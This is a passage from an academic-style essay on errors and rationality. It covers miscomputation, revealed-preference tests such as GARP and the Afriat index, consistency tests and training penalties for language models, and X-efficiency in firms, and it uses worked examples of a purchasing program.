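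Vermaas and colleagues respond by splitting the design stance into two forms. The first assigns purposes to parts without assuming a designer, while the second also attributes goals and beliefs to the designer. An engineer who had only version B's code could use the first form and conclude that the toner routine's purpose is to find high prices, and that it works. If the engineer also knew that the company had asked for low costs, the same routine would look like a programmer's mistake.

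### Are people too irrational for the intentional stance?

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in the early 1980s, Stich (2011) objects that people are too irrational to be intentional systems in Dennett's sense. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. Stich imagines an astronaut who works out a control setting by hand, makes a mistake and sends the spacecraft into a spin. We can easily say that the astronaut believed the setting was right because of a faulty calculation. If we could only describe people as ideally rational, this explanation would make no sense.

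Stich also disagrees about what we do when a prediction fails. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little change, the obvious explanation is that the boy is not yet good at mental arithmetic. Stich would suppose this before attributing to the boy an odd belief, such as that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or a goal, such as cheating him.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, advises us to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as circumstances dictate. In passages that Stich quotes, Dennett accepts that we learn about people's weaknesses from experience, but insists that this knowledge rests on a framework of what people ought to believe and do. He compares building a permitted level of error into the theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves. Dennett also argues that natural selection makes creatures mostly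 rational.

Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs and habits of reasoning, even if the beliefs are false or the reasoning is invalid. He suggests that we compare other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal. We can then easily describe familiar mistakes, and we struggle only with errors we cannot imagine making.

Stich gives the better account of how we ordinarily explain mistakes, but Dennett's chess analogy still holds for the standard of correctness. An illegal move remains illegal however many players make it, and we can tell that the boy gave the wrong change only if we know the correct sum. Comparing the boy with ourselves helps explain why he got it wrong, though such comparisons are a less reliable guide to software. We would recognise the mistake at once if a clerk confused the price of a box of toner with the price of a cartridge, but a program can fail in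 ways that no clerk would.

### Errors of the machine and errors of its makers

Philosophers of computing have tried to separate a machine's errors from those of the people who make it. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classify computing errors and treat malfunction, in the usual sense, as only one type. They distinguish errors of functioning, which occur when a physical system fails to operate correctly, from errors of design, which they attribute to the system's producers and trace through the stages of production. The table gives an example from each stage. The examples in the third column come from *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014), which mostly discusses a program for calculating factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

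| Where the error arises | Kind of error | Simple example | In the purchasing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of function | Design | Defining the factorial for real numbers when the task concerns integers | Comparing unit prices when the company also pays for delivery |
| Algorithm | Design | Adding at a step that should multiply | Comparing the price of a box with the price of a cartridge |
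| Code | Design | Writing x + y instead of x × y | Writing "greater than" instead of "less than" for toner |
| Physical operation | Functioning | A cooling fan stops and the processor overheats | A faulty memory chip changes a stored price |

*Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) classifies errors by their cause: slips of attention, such as typing errors; lapses of memory, such as using the wrong name for a command; mistakes of logic, such as a badly designed algorithm; and failures of the system itself, which the programmer cannot control.

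In *Miscomputation in software*, Petricek (2017) paraphrases Fresco and Primiero's classes as slips, failures and mistakes, where a mistake is an error in thinking through the specification. Petricek notes that a programmer who treats the tests as the specification can have slips and mistakes but no failures. If the company tested version B only on paper and treated those tests as its specification, the program would fully meet the specification, and the error would be leaving toner out of it.

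Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, denies that design errors are errors of computation. A computer has no access to its programmer's intentions. If the programmer reverses a sign and the computer carries out the instruction, the computer has computed correctly and the programmer has made the mistake.

Dewhurst extends the argument to broken hardware. An AND gate is a circuit that gives a positive output only if both inputs are positive, while an OR gate needs just one positive input. Suppose a change in sensitivity makes an AND gate behave like an OR gate. Dewhurst accepts that the gate may have malfunctioned but denies that it miscomputes. In his view, a physical computer follows whatever rule its structure embodies, so the altered gate follows its new rule perfectly.

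This avoids Kripke's circle, because the machine's structure determines the rule. But it also means that no computation can be wrong, so the reason for calling the gate faulty has to come from something other than that structure, such as the circuit diagram. Dewhurst discusses the philosopher Tucker's proposal to separate a mechanism's proper function, which depends on its designer's intentions or its selection history, from its actual function, which depends only on its structure. Tucker calls a mismatch between the two a miscomputation. Dewhurst agrees that such mismatches explain what people usually mean by "miscomputation", but would rather reserve "computation" for the actual function.

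The remaining disagreement is mostly about terminology. On either view, the gate needs replacing and version B needs new code. Dewhurst's best practical argument for dropping the word is that it covers problems with little in common, since a programming error and a broken part need different diagnoses and repairs.

### Can software malfunction?

Floridi and colleagues argue that software cannot malfunction in the way other artefacts can. They distinguish two ways for an artefact to go wrong. It dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective than we can justifiably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor that has lost a few teeth and sometimes fails to start the engine. It misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

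If we set hardware aside, every copy of a program does the same thing, so no copy can be less reliable than the others. When a programmer writes x + y instead of x × y, all the copies add, as the code specifies. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, and that a single copy cannot misfunction because there are no normal copies to compare it with. In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used the same file name as the operating system's startup instructions, and several thousand computers could no longer start. Every copy had the flaw, which Floridi and colleagues trace to the update's design.

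They allow that software can malfunction in one loose sense. A program as a whole misfunctions if it has a harmful side effect that a comparable program lacks. For example, a word processor might restart whenever someone switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while a rival does not. If there were no rival, we could compare the word processor with a possible program that met the same requirements without restarting.

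Floridi and colleagues allow that software can fail its users, but they trace each failure to hardware or to someone's design, not to the software itself. This distinction matters for repair, because replacing a worn starter motor fixes that car, while reinstalling version B would bring back the same reversed sign. The distinction is harder to apply to an AI model that learned its behaviour in training, because no programmer wrote the rule it uses to choose.

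### Standards from outside the behaviour

A departure from a standard can be called a malfunction if someone could state the standard without looking at the behaviour in question. Several standards meet this condition, and they can classify the same orders differently. Suppose 50 offices run the purchasing program and all of them buy the more expensive toner. A programmer might have reversed a sign in the code by accident, all 50 machines might have memory chips from a bad batch, or the designer might have added an exception on purpose without telling the company.

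| Standard | Accidental reversed sign | Bad memory chips | Deliberate exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's stated objective | Departs | Departs | Departs |
| The designer's intention | Departs | Departs | Conforms |
| The code as written | Conforms | Departs | Conforms |
| The other 49 copies | Conforms | Conforms | Conforms |

Comparing copies of a machine is useful when one office's copy behaves unlike the rest, but it cannot reveal a fault that they all share. Floridi and colleagues similarly say that we should expect a cheap dart gun to be as accurate as others of its type, but should not judge a broken one against other broken ones.

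Comparing behaviour with the company's stated objective is the best way to notice that something is wrong, because it works whatever the cause. The comparison does not show what is wrong, however, and the objective itself may be a poor one, as when it favours cheap toner that clogs the printers.

A user's needs can also serve as a standard. The philosopher Maarten Franssen proposes that a thing malfunctions if someone wants the result it is meant to produce, but its features give them a reason not to use it. Floridi and colleagues think this covers too much, since pollution is a reason not to drive a car, but we do not call every petrol car faulty. They add the condition that the harm must be avoidable, so the standard depends on the available alternatives. They expect that people may come to see exhaust fumes as a malfunction as cleaner cars become common at similar prices.

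People's own choices are the hardest case. When a shopper buys expensive toner for her home printer, no employer has set her an objective and no designer has specified how she should choose. Natural selection may explain what her eyes are for, but not which cartridge she should buy. As Sugden argued, inconsistency alone does not show which of her purchases are errors. But a shopping list she wrote before leaving home could serve as a standard for judging them.

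## How close to maximising are the choices that people and AI models make?

A shopper with no list may have no standard for judging any one purchase, but her purchases can still be inconsistent with each other. Economists have a test for such inconsistencies and several indices that measure how serious they are.

The test applies to choices under a budget. Suppose the company gives the purchasing program 10 a month to spend on boxes of paper and cartridges of toner, and prices change between May and June.

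| Month | Price of paper | Price of toner | What the program buys | Cost | Cost of the other month's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 2 | 1 | 4 boxes, 2 cartridges | 10 | 8 |
| June | 1 | 2 | 2 boxes, 4 cartridges | 10 | 8 |

In May, the program could have bought the June bundle and had 2 left to spend, so if more is always better, it must prefer the May bundle. In June, it could have bought the May bundle and had 2 left, so it must prefer the June bundle, which means no single ranking fits both choices.

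### GARP and Afriat's theorem

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind. At purchase t, the buyer faces prices pₜ and chooses bundle xₜ, and any bundle x would cost pₜ·x. The bundle xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if xₛ cost no more at those prices (pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ), and strictly revealed preferred if xₛ cost less. A record of purchases satisfies GARP if it contains no chain in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. The program violates GARP because its purchases contain such a chain of two bundles. With three or more goods, a longer chain can form a contradiction even if no two purchases conflict.

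Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with quantity will satisfy GARP, because a forbidden chain would require some bundle to have more utility than itself. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem as an equivalence between several claims, including these three:

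1. The record satisfies GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases.
3. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best that the buyer could afford.

We can use the numbers in the second claim to construct the function in the third. We can read uₜ as the utility of bundle t and λₜ as the value of a little more money at the time. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across all the purchases. For example, suppose the program had bought 2.5 boxes and 5 cartridges in May, and 5 boxes and 2.5 cartridges in June. Each bundle would have cost 12.5 in the other month, so these choices satisfy GARP. One possible utility function for P boxes and T cartridges, constructed this way, is the smaller of 2P + T and P + 2T. Both purchases have a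 utility of 10, and no other bundle within either budget has a higher utility.

We assume that more is better, which rules out a utility function that scores all bundles equally. If any increasing utility function fits a finite record of purchases, a concave one does too, so purchases alone can never show that a buyer's utility function isn't concave.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the theorem to an adversary's radar rather than a shopper. A drone's manoeuvres take the place of prices, and the radar's responses take the place of purchases. If the responses satisfy GARP, an observer can construct a set of utility functions that the radar might be maximising and use them to predict what it will do next.

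### What an index of 0.8 means

GARP is a pass-or-fail test. In 1973, Afriat proposed a score, the critical cost efficiency index or Afriat index. To calculate it, we multiply every budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and count the chosen bundle as preferred to another only if the other would have fitted within the reduced budget. The index is the largest e at which no contradictions remain (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

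At e = 0.8, each of the program's budgets shrinks to 8. The other month's bundle costs exactly 8, so neither bundle is strictly preferred and the contradiction disappears. The contradiction remains at any higher e, so the Afriat index is 0.8.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) prove in *Are consumers rational?* that a record passes at level e if and only if some well-behaved utility function assigns every purchase at least as much utility as the best bundle that a fraction e of the budget could have bought. For the program, one such function is the smaller of 2P + T and P + 2T. It assigns both of the program's purchases a utility of 8, the most that a budget of 8 could have achieved. By that standard, the program wasted a fifth of its money each month.

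But that function is one of the most favourable to the program, and the company may have a different one. Suppose each box of paper is useful only with a cartridge of toner. The program gets two usable pairs a month. A pair costs 3, so the program has spent 10 on what it could have bought for 6, and its waste is 40%. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, describe 1 minus the index as the share of the budget that a person may waste through inconsistent choices. The person can lose more than that by another standard. The index guarantees only that the waste is at least 20% in one of the two months, whichever increasing utility function we choose.

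A buyer can also waste money while choosing consistently. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes purchases that satisfy GARP although the buyer could clearly have saved money by buying the bigger bundle when prices were lower. Suppose paper and toner both cost 1 in July, when the buyer purchases one of each, and both cost 2 in August, when it purchases five of each. The July budget of 2 could not have paid for the August bundle, so the choices satisfy GARP. Yet swapping the two purchases would have cut the total from 22 to 14. GARP takes the amount spent each month as given, so it doesn't measure whether the timing was sensible.

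The test may even miss the program's original fault of choosing the more expensive supplier. If version B pays 100 for toner that the other supplier sells for 90, and the record contains only the price paid, 100 looks like the market price. To detect the fault, we have to treat each supplier's toner as a separate good. Suppose version B orders one cartridge at a time, and each supplier is the more expensive one for five of the ten toner orders. Version B then buys from each supplier when the other is cheaper, so its index on those orders is 0.9.

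### Which errors count as small?

A program that made only two of those ten errors, one with each supplier, would also score 0.9, because the Afriat index depends on how much the budgets must be cut to remove every contradiction, not on how many contradictions there are. Other indices use different criteria for which errors count as small.

The Houtman–Maks index is based on the smallest number of purchases we must drop to make the rest consistent. That number is five for version B's ten toner orders, but one for the program with two errors. The index is useful if we think of errors as occasional lapses, but it ignores how much each lapse cost. Varian's index allows a different cut for each budget, so one bad month need not reduce the budgets for all the others. For the paper and toner purchases, cutting either month's budget by just over 20% is enough to remove the inconsistency, with no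 cut to the other.

A money pump index measures how much a trader could make from the contradictions. If May's and June's prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each bundle for 8 in the month when it was cheap and sell it to the program for 10 in the month when the program bought it. The trader would make 4 for every 20 the program spent, an index of 0.2. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that money pump indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, whereas the Afriat index can equal 1 despite a violation if some bundle costs exactly the whole budget. But a money pump index may jump after a tiny change in what someone buys, which makes it less suitable for training AI models.

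De Clippel and Rozen (2018), in *Consumer Theory with Misperceived Tastes*, measure the size of errors in judgement rather than an amount of money. When a box costs as much as two cartridges, a buyer who has divided the budget perfectly should be just willing to give up two cartridges for one more box. Their index is the smallest percentage error in such trade-offs that would reconcile all the purchases with one utility function. They assume that the function is smooth and that a buyer who has more of one good would give up less of the other to get another unit of it.

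The program's May bundle has two more boxes of paper and two fewer cartridges than its June bundle, so switching between them trades boxes for cartridges one for one. If the program has stable tastes of this kind, a box must be worth less than one cartridge to it in May, when it has plenty of paper, or more than one cartridge in June, when it has little. But it bought as if a box were worth two cartridges in May and half a cartridge in June. In at least one month, it was wrong by more than a factor of two, so the index is 0.5.

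The difference between the indices is clearer if the bundles are almost the same. Suppose the program had bought 3.4 boxes and 3.2 cartridges in May, and 3.2 boxes and 3.4 cartridges in June. Each bundle still costs 10 in the month it was bought, but the other bundle would now have cost 9.8 that month.

| Index | What counts as a small error | Original purchases | Nearly identical bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
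| Afriat (as 1 minus the index) | A small cut in all budgets removes the contradictions | 20% | 2% |
| Varian | Small cuts, set separately for each budget, remove them | Just over 20% in one month | Just over 2% in one month |
| Houtman–Maks | Dropping a few purchases removes them | 1 of 2 purchases | 1 of 2 purchases |
| Money pump | A trader could extract little money | 20% | 2% |
| De Clippel and Rozen | The buyer slightly misjudges a trade-off | 50% | 50% |

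De Clippel and Rozen show that their index is never smaller than Afriat's loss. The two are equal when the program buys only paper in May and only toner in June, since each bundle would have cost half as much in the other month. Their index also works when budget lines aren't straight. If bananas cost 1 each up to five and 0.5 each after that, "half the budget" could mean half the money or every affordable bundle shrunk by half, and Afriat's method gives no reason to prefer either. But De Clippel and Rozen's index needs stronger assumptions about tastes than the Afriat index does.

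None of these indices identifies the cause of an error. In *Relaxed Optimization*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) say that a later version of their framework covers measurement errors and information the analyst cannot see, as well as misperception by the consumer. For example, a program that received an unrecorded discount could appear to have misjudged a trade-off.

### Could a random buyer pass?

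A good score is weak evidence of maximising if random choices would usually get one too. Suppose a buyer chooses at random in May and again in June, with every division of the 10 equally likely. The choices contradict each other only if the buyer spends more than two thirds of the budget on paper in May and more than two thirds on toner in June. Each has a 1 in 3 chance, so both happen with a chance of 1 in 9, and the buyer passes GARP eight times out of nine.

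Stephen Bronars turned this idea into a benchmark in 1987, following Gary Becker's earlier model of consumers who choose at random. An analyst simulates many random buyers facing the same budgets as the real one, and the power of the test is the share of them who fail it. In the example, the power is only 11%. Power is higher when there are more purchases and when prices vary enough for the budgets to cross. If only income changes and prices stay the same, a buyer who spends the whole budget each time cannot violate GARP.

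In 2011, Beatty and Crawford proposed a related measure, the pass rate of real people minus that of random buyers. If 95% of people passed the test for May and June, the difference would be only 6 percentage points.

Economists must also decide how high an Afriat index should be before they call someone nearly rational. As Cherchye and colleagues recount, Hal Varian suggested 0.95 but admitted his reason was mainly sentimental. Choi and co-authors used 0.90 in a 2007 experiment because most simulated random buyers scored below that. A cut-off that suits one set of budgets may be too easy to meet with another.

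Cherchye and colleagues instead calculate a separate threshold for each buyer. Most tests presume that people maximise utility until the data refute it. Theirs presumes that a buyer chooses at random until the data suggest otherwise. It works as follows:

1. Record the proportions in which the buyer combined the goods at each purchase, such as two boxes of paper to one cartridge.
2. Keep the budgets fixed and shuffle these proportions among them, scaling each bundle so that it uses up its budget.
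3. Calculate the Afriat index of every shuffled record.
4. Reject random choice at the 5% level if at most 5% of the arrangements, including the real one, score as high as the real record.

If the buyer ignores prices, every arrangement is equally likely, so the real one should not tend to score higher than the others. In the paper's example, nine purchases have an index of 0.984, and 2.49% of the 362,880 possible arrangements score at least as high. The test therefore rejects random choice at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The program's two purchases have only two possible arrangements. The other one is the consistent record from the discussion of Afriat's theorem, which has an index of 1, so the real record scores lower. Even if the real record had an index of 1, the test could not reject random choice at either level, because at least one of the two arrangements, or 50%, would score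 that high.

In this test, a random buyer may favour some proportions of goods over others but chooses them without regard to prices. In Cherchye and colleagues' example, Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, Bob always buys one of cereal for every two of milk, and chance decides who shops each week. The household counts as a random buyer although Ann and Bob each have consistent tastes. The test also cannot distinguish a random buyer from someone who always buys goods in one fixed proportion, because shuffling identical proportions changes nothing.

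Cherchye and colleagues applied the test to an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and one or two others at varying exchange rates, and to the supermarket purchases that 494 American consumers made from 1991 to 1993.

| Data | Buyers | Choices per buyer | Random choice rejected at 5% | Rejected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with one other person | 76 | 50 | 82% of buyers | 72% |
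| Sharing with two other people | 65 | 50 | 92% | 83% |
| Supermarket food | 494 | Up to 26 | 30% | 10% |

The supermarket shoppers had a median Afriat index of 0.97, which would pass most of the usual cut-offs. But for 70% of them, the test could not rule out at the 5% level that they had ignored prices. A score of 0.97 can therefore be weak evidence of maximisation, although this result doesn't show that they shopped at random.

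Cherchye and colleagues also tested whether the shoppers nearly maximised a stricter kind of utility function, in which money left for other goods adds to utility one for one. The median index fell to 0.84, but the share of shoppers for whom the test rejected random choice at the 1% level rose from 10% to 24%. The share rose because random buyers score so low on this test that even a mediocre score can distinguish a real shopper from them.

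Few people are perfectly consistent in a demanding experiment. Ahn and co-authors had 154 people divide a budget among three assets 50 times, at widely varying prices. Dembo and colleagues report that only 20 of them satisfied GARP. None fully met the stricter requirement of maximising expected utility with the three possible outcomes equally likely. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, report an average Afriat index of 0.870 for the group. They also cite a 2022 study by Nitsch and co-authors which found such scores highly sensitive to experimental design, so a person's score is not a fixed trait.

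### Tests on language models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave the same budget tasks to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (November 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version), and two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). All four are several generations behind the leading models of late 2026.

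In each of 25 rounds, each model divided 100 points between two accounts. The exchange rates between points and money differed each time. In the risk task, chance decided which account would pay out. In the social task, one account belonged to the model and the other to another agent. The payments were hypothetical. In the baseline condition, the models answered one question at a time, saw their earlier answers and could name any number of points. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each model and task, then varied the format.

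| Model | Task | Baseline | All 25 questions in one prompt | Choice from 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
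| Qwen2.5 7B | Social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

People in comparable experiments had average Afriat indices between 0.881 and 0.980 on risk and between 0.860 and 0.967 on social choices. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in both tasks, so their choices were more consistent than people's. The test had some power to detect inconsistent choices, since simulated random agents scored significantly lower than all four models.

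Putting all the questions in one prompt mattered little for the two larger models but a great deal for the smaller ones. Qwen2.5's score on risk fell from 0.980, at the top of the human range, to 0.739, well below that range. The budgets were of the same kind in both formats, so the low score can't be a stable property of the model's tastes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt may not support step-by-step reasoning.

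A program that always put 50 points in each account, without reading the exchange rates, would also earn a perfect score of 1, because an even split maximises the product of the two payoffs. The scores alone therefore don't show whether a model weighed its options or followed a fixed rule.

Consistency in a budget task does not guarantee sensible shopping either. GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, sometimes failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical listings in Allouah and colleagues' web shop. The listings' positions on the screen and other details in the shop could distract a model, while the budget task had only two accounts and their exchange rates.

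Evidence on the effect of roles is mixed. Wang and colleagues assigned the models a gender, age, education level, ethnicity or occupation, and none of these significantly changed their consistency. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which specialised roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Andrews also reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on four kinds of budget task in a 2023 study by Chen and co-authors, but notes that tasks with only two goods and few budgets leave little room for contradictions.

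### Using the axioms to evaluate and train models

Andrews proposes using 1 minus the Afriat index both to evaluate AI models and as a penalty in training. A developer would give a model a fixed role, ask it to divide a series of budgets at randomly drawn prices, and calculate the index from its answers, without anyone having to label the right ones. The developer could also describe each problem in several ways, so that a model whose choices changed with the wording would incur a penalty. Random prices make it very unlikely that the index will be perfect despite a violation, because a bundle chosen from one budget almost never costs exactly the whole of another.

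Andrews suggests similar penalties for beliefs. If a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain also at 60%, it should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. It would spend 1.20 and receive 1 either way, a sure loss of 0.20. The penalty is the largest such loss, relative to the size of the bets. A further penalty applies when choices under uncertainty don't fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function. The paper sets out the mathematics but does not train or test a model.

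Aguiar and Kashaev took Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series, and trained it further on the purchases of simulated consumers who satisfied GARP. They then used it to predict the choices of the 154 people in the experiment by Ahn and co-authors. The extra training reduced its error by 31% when predicting the next bundle and by 17–18% when predicting the next 5, 10 or 15 choices.

The improvement is notable because 134 of those people violated GARP. Assuming perfect maximisation helped predict what people would buy even though most of them did not maximise perfectly. When the model predicted ten choices ahead, however, the extra training made its forecasts worse for 33 people. People with a higher Afriat index were easier to predict, but the correlation was only 0.46, which Aguiar and Kashaev consider too weak for deciding whose choices the model should predict.

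### A perfect score for the wrong objective

Suppose the company again needs one cartridge for every box of paper, and a second program spends its whole budget on toner every month. It buys 10 cartridges in May and 5 in June. It could have afforded the June bundle in May, but the May bundle would have cost 20 in June, which was over budget. Its choices therefore satisfy GARP and have an Afriat index of 1, but the office can't print anything because it has no paper. The original program scores only 0.8 but supplies two usable pairs of one cartridge and one box a month.

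Tests of language models show the same gap between consistency and goals. Wang and colleagues found that assigning personas had no significant effect on models' consistency in the budget tasks, but significantly changed their choices in 36% of comparisons in a separate set of games. A persona can therefore change the goals a model appears to have without making its choices less consistent. According to Andrews, a 2025 study by Mazeika and co-authors found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. Later stress tests found substantial inconsistency, so researchers still dispute how coherent those goals are.

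A developer who trained the two purchasing programs with the consistency penalty alone would penalise the one that supplies the office and leave the one that buys only toner unchanged. To correct the toner-only program, the developer would also have to tell it that the office needs paper. Andrews accepts this limit and proposes the penalties only as a supplement to other training signals.

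## Can a firm or a market be efficient when its members do not optimise?

The toner-only program wastes its whole budget despite choosing with perfect consistency, but a firm or a market can come close to the best possible result even when its members choose badly. To see when this happens, we have to measure the efficiency of the whole group, which economists first did for firms.

### Farrell's measure

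Suppose the company has a print shop that makes 80 boxes of leaflets a day with staff, machines and paper that could have made 100. Its technical efficiency by Farrell's measure is 80/100, or 0.8. The shop could have made 25% more with the same inputs or, if output rises in proportion to inputs, the same 80 boxes with 20% less of each input.

The measure also covers the mix of inputs. The shop spends 500 a day. Without waste, the same mix would produce 80 boxes for 400, and a cheaper mix, with less labour and more machine time, would produce them for 360. The shop scores 400/500 = 0.8 for avoiding waste and 360/400 = 0.9 for its mix. Its cost efficiency is the product of the two, 0.72. The purchasing program scores much higher, at 90/91 or about 0.99, even though it gets one order in ten wrong.

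It is hard to know that 100 boxes were possible. Farrell used the best firms in the data to estimate the frontier, which is the most that a firm can make from given inputs. If every print shop leaves its machines idle for two hours a day, the best of them still score 1, or fully efficient. This matters because, as Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell report, a growing number of countries use Farrell's ideas to regulate public utilities, and the World Health Organization uses them to compare health systems.

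### Waste inside the firm

There was little use for such scores in standard 1960s theory, which assumed that every firm got the most out of its inputs. Economists looked for inefficiency in markets, such as when a monopoly charges too much and its customers buy too little. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, Leibenstein (1966) argued that this was a smaller problem than inefficiency inside firms.

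Economists usually estimate the harm from a monopoly as half the excess price multiplied by the sales lost because of it. Leibenstein applied this to deliberately large numbers, supposing that monopolies produce half of national output and charge 20% too much, and that each 1% increase in price cuts sales by 1.5%. The loss is ½ × 0.20 × 0.30 × ½, or 1.5% of national income. Most of the estimates he collected for actual monopolies and tariffs were between 0.01% and 1%.

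Differences between firms with similar equipment were much larger. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for many years one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. The less productive refinery began to catch up when new managers took over the same workforce. Advisers from the International Labour Organization rearranged factories and working methods in countries from Israel to Indonesia, without adding capital, and often cut unit costs by more than 25%. Leibenstein called the gap between what firms produce and what they could produce X-inefficiency. The X stands for "unknown" (Frantz, 2018, *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*).

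Leibenstein conceded that these firms might not be typical and that some of the improvements involved extra inputs. He was also comparing losses across whole economies with losses in single factories, which exaggerates the contrast.

Leibenstein's explanation was that a firm's inputs don't determine its output. A labour contract specifies the wage but leaves much of the pace and quality of the work to the worker. Some inputs, such as good management, are hard to buy, and nobody knows exactly what a plant could produce if its managers organised it differently. Competitors also copy each other's methods and tacitly cooperate, so slack can persist. In a later essay, *The General X-Efficiency Paradigm and the Role of the Entrepreneur*, he added that inertia may keep people in a poor way of working because changing it is psychologically hard.

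### Is slack a kind of output?

George Stigler, a leading defender of standard price theory, replied to Leibenstein in 1976. If the print shop's staff work slowly, the shop makes fewer leaflets, but the staff enjoy more leisure, which they also value. If one farmer grows more than another on similar land, the difference may come from knowledge that the less productive farmer has good reason not to pay for. Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken (2023), in *Waste*, quote Stigler's view that "the producer is always at a production frontier", although one producer's frontier may be higher than another's. On this view, nobody is inefficient by their own objective. Any remaining waste is error, and Stigler thought waste would not be a useful concept until economists had a theory of error.

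Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, answered that X-inefficiency came from incomplete contracts, workers' discretion over effort and a failure to maximise, not from ignorance or mistakes. His 1966 paper gives some evidence for this. Advisers who returned to factories in India and Pakistan found that some had gone back to their old methods, although the managers had already used the better ones. Ignorance explains this poorly, but a preference for leisure is plausible, since the new methods may have taken more effort to supervise.

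The history of working hours is harder to explain by leisure. Experiments during and after the First World War found that cutting the working day, for example from ten hours to eight, often increased total output. In those cases workers gained free time and firms gained production, so the long day was not a trade-off between the two. Stigler would have to say that the firms didn't know a shorter day would raise output, and that finding out wasn't worth the cost.

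Leisure and the cost of knowledge can together explain any case, just as an unrestricted utility function can fit any behaviour. A critic can treat Leibenstein's inertia the same way, by counting the discomfort of changing a routine as a loss of utility to the worker.

The dispute is easier to settle if we say whose objective we mean. Suppose the 20 missing boxes would be worth 200 a day to the print shop's owner. If the staff value their slower pace at 300, no deal could make both sides better off, so the slack is inefficient for the owner but not for the group. If the staff value it at only 50, the owner could pay them 100 to speed up and both sides would gain. The slack is then wasteful by everyone's objectives, even if each person does the best they can under the existing contract. It persists because the owner can't easily specify or check the pace of work. Stigler could count checking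 as another real cost, but we can at least try to measure it.

Stigler's argument therefore defends the staff against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't show that the print shop is efficient by its owner's specified objective. Koskela and colleagues also point out that Stigler considers only decisions, although much waste arises, without anyone choosing it, when people carry decisions out. The shop could plan the ideal print run and still lose paper whenever a machine jammed.

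Later studies often test whether firms become more efficient under pressure. Frantz cites research on Spanish banks, whose average efficiency score rose from 0.53 in 1985 to 0.79 in 1995 as the government deregulated them. This fits Leibenstein's theory, but it also fits Stigler's, because managers have more reason to reduce slack when they could lose their jobs over it. Frantz notes that such studies rarely test the psychological causes. In *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz* (2012), he describes the evidence consistent with X-efficiency as overwhelming, but accepts that a committed neoclassical economist could explain it away.

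### Separating waste from luck

Frantz puts the average efficiency score across many industries and countries at about 0.8. Such scores depend on how the analyst treats luck. If a power cut costs the print shop 20 boxes, it has had a bad day, but it hasn't necessarily wasted anything. Stochastic frontier analysis, which economists introduced in 1977, tries to separate luck from waste with an equation for each firm:

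log output = log frontier output + v − u

Here v is luck, which can be positive or negative, and u is inefficiency, which is never below zero. We can't separate the two for a single firm. If the frontier for an average day is 100 boxes and the shop makes 80, it may have had bad luck and wasted nothing. Or it may have had good luck and been able to make 105, in which case its efficiency was 80/105, or 0.76.

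With many firms, the analyst can use the shape of the results. Luck should push as many firms up as down, while inefficiency only pushes them down. If both are present, the firms' results will have a longer tail on the low side. A common version of the method works as follows:

1. Estimate the average log output for each combination of inputs, and record how far each firm is above or below it.
2. Cube these differences and average them. Symmetrical luck contributes nothing to this average, because the positive and negative cubes cancel.
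3. Assume that u follows a half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, whose width is σ. The average cube should then be about −0.218σ³.
4. Solve for σ. For example, an average cube of −0.00174 gives σ = 0.2, which implies an average efficiency of about 0.86.
5. Attribute the remaining variation to luck.

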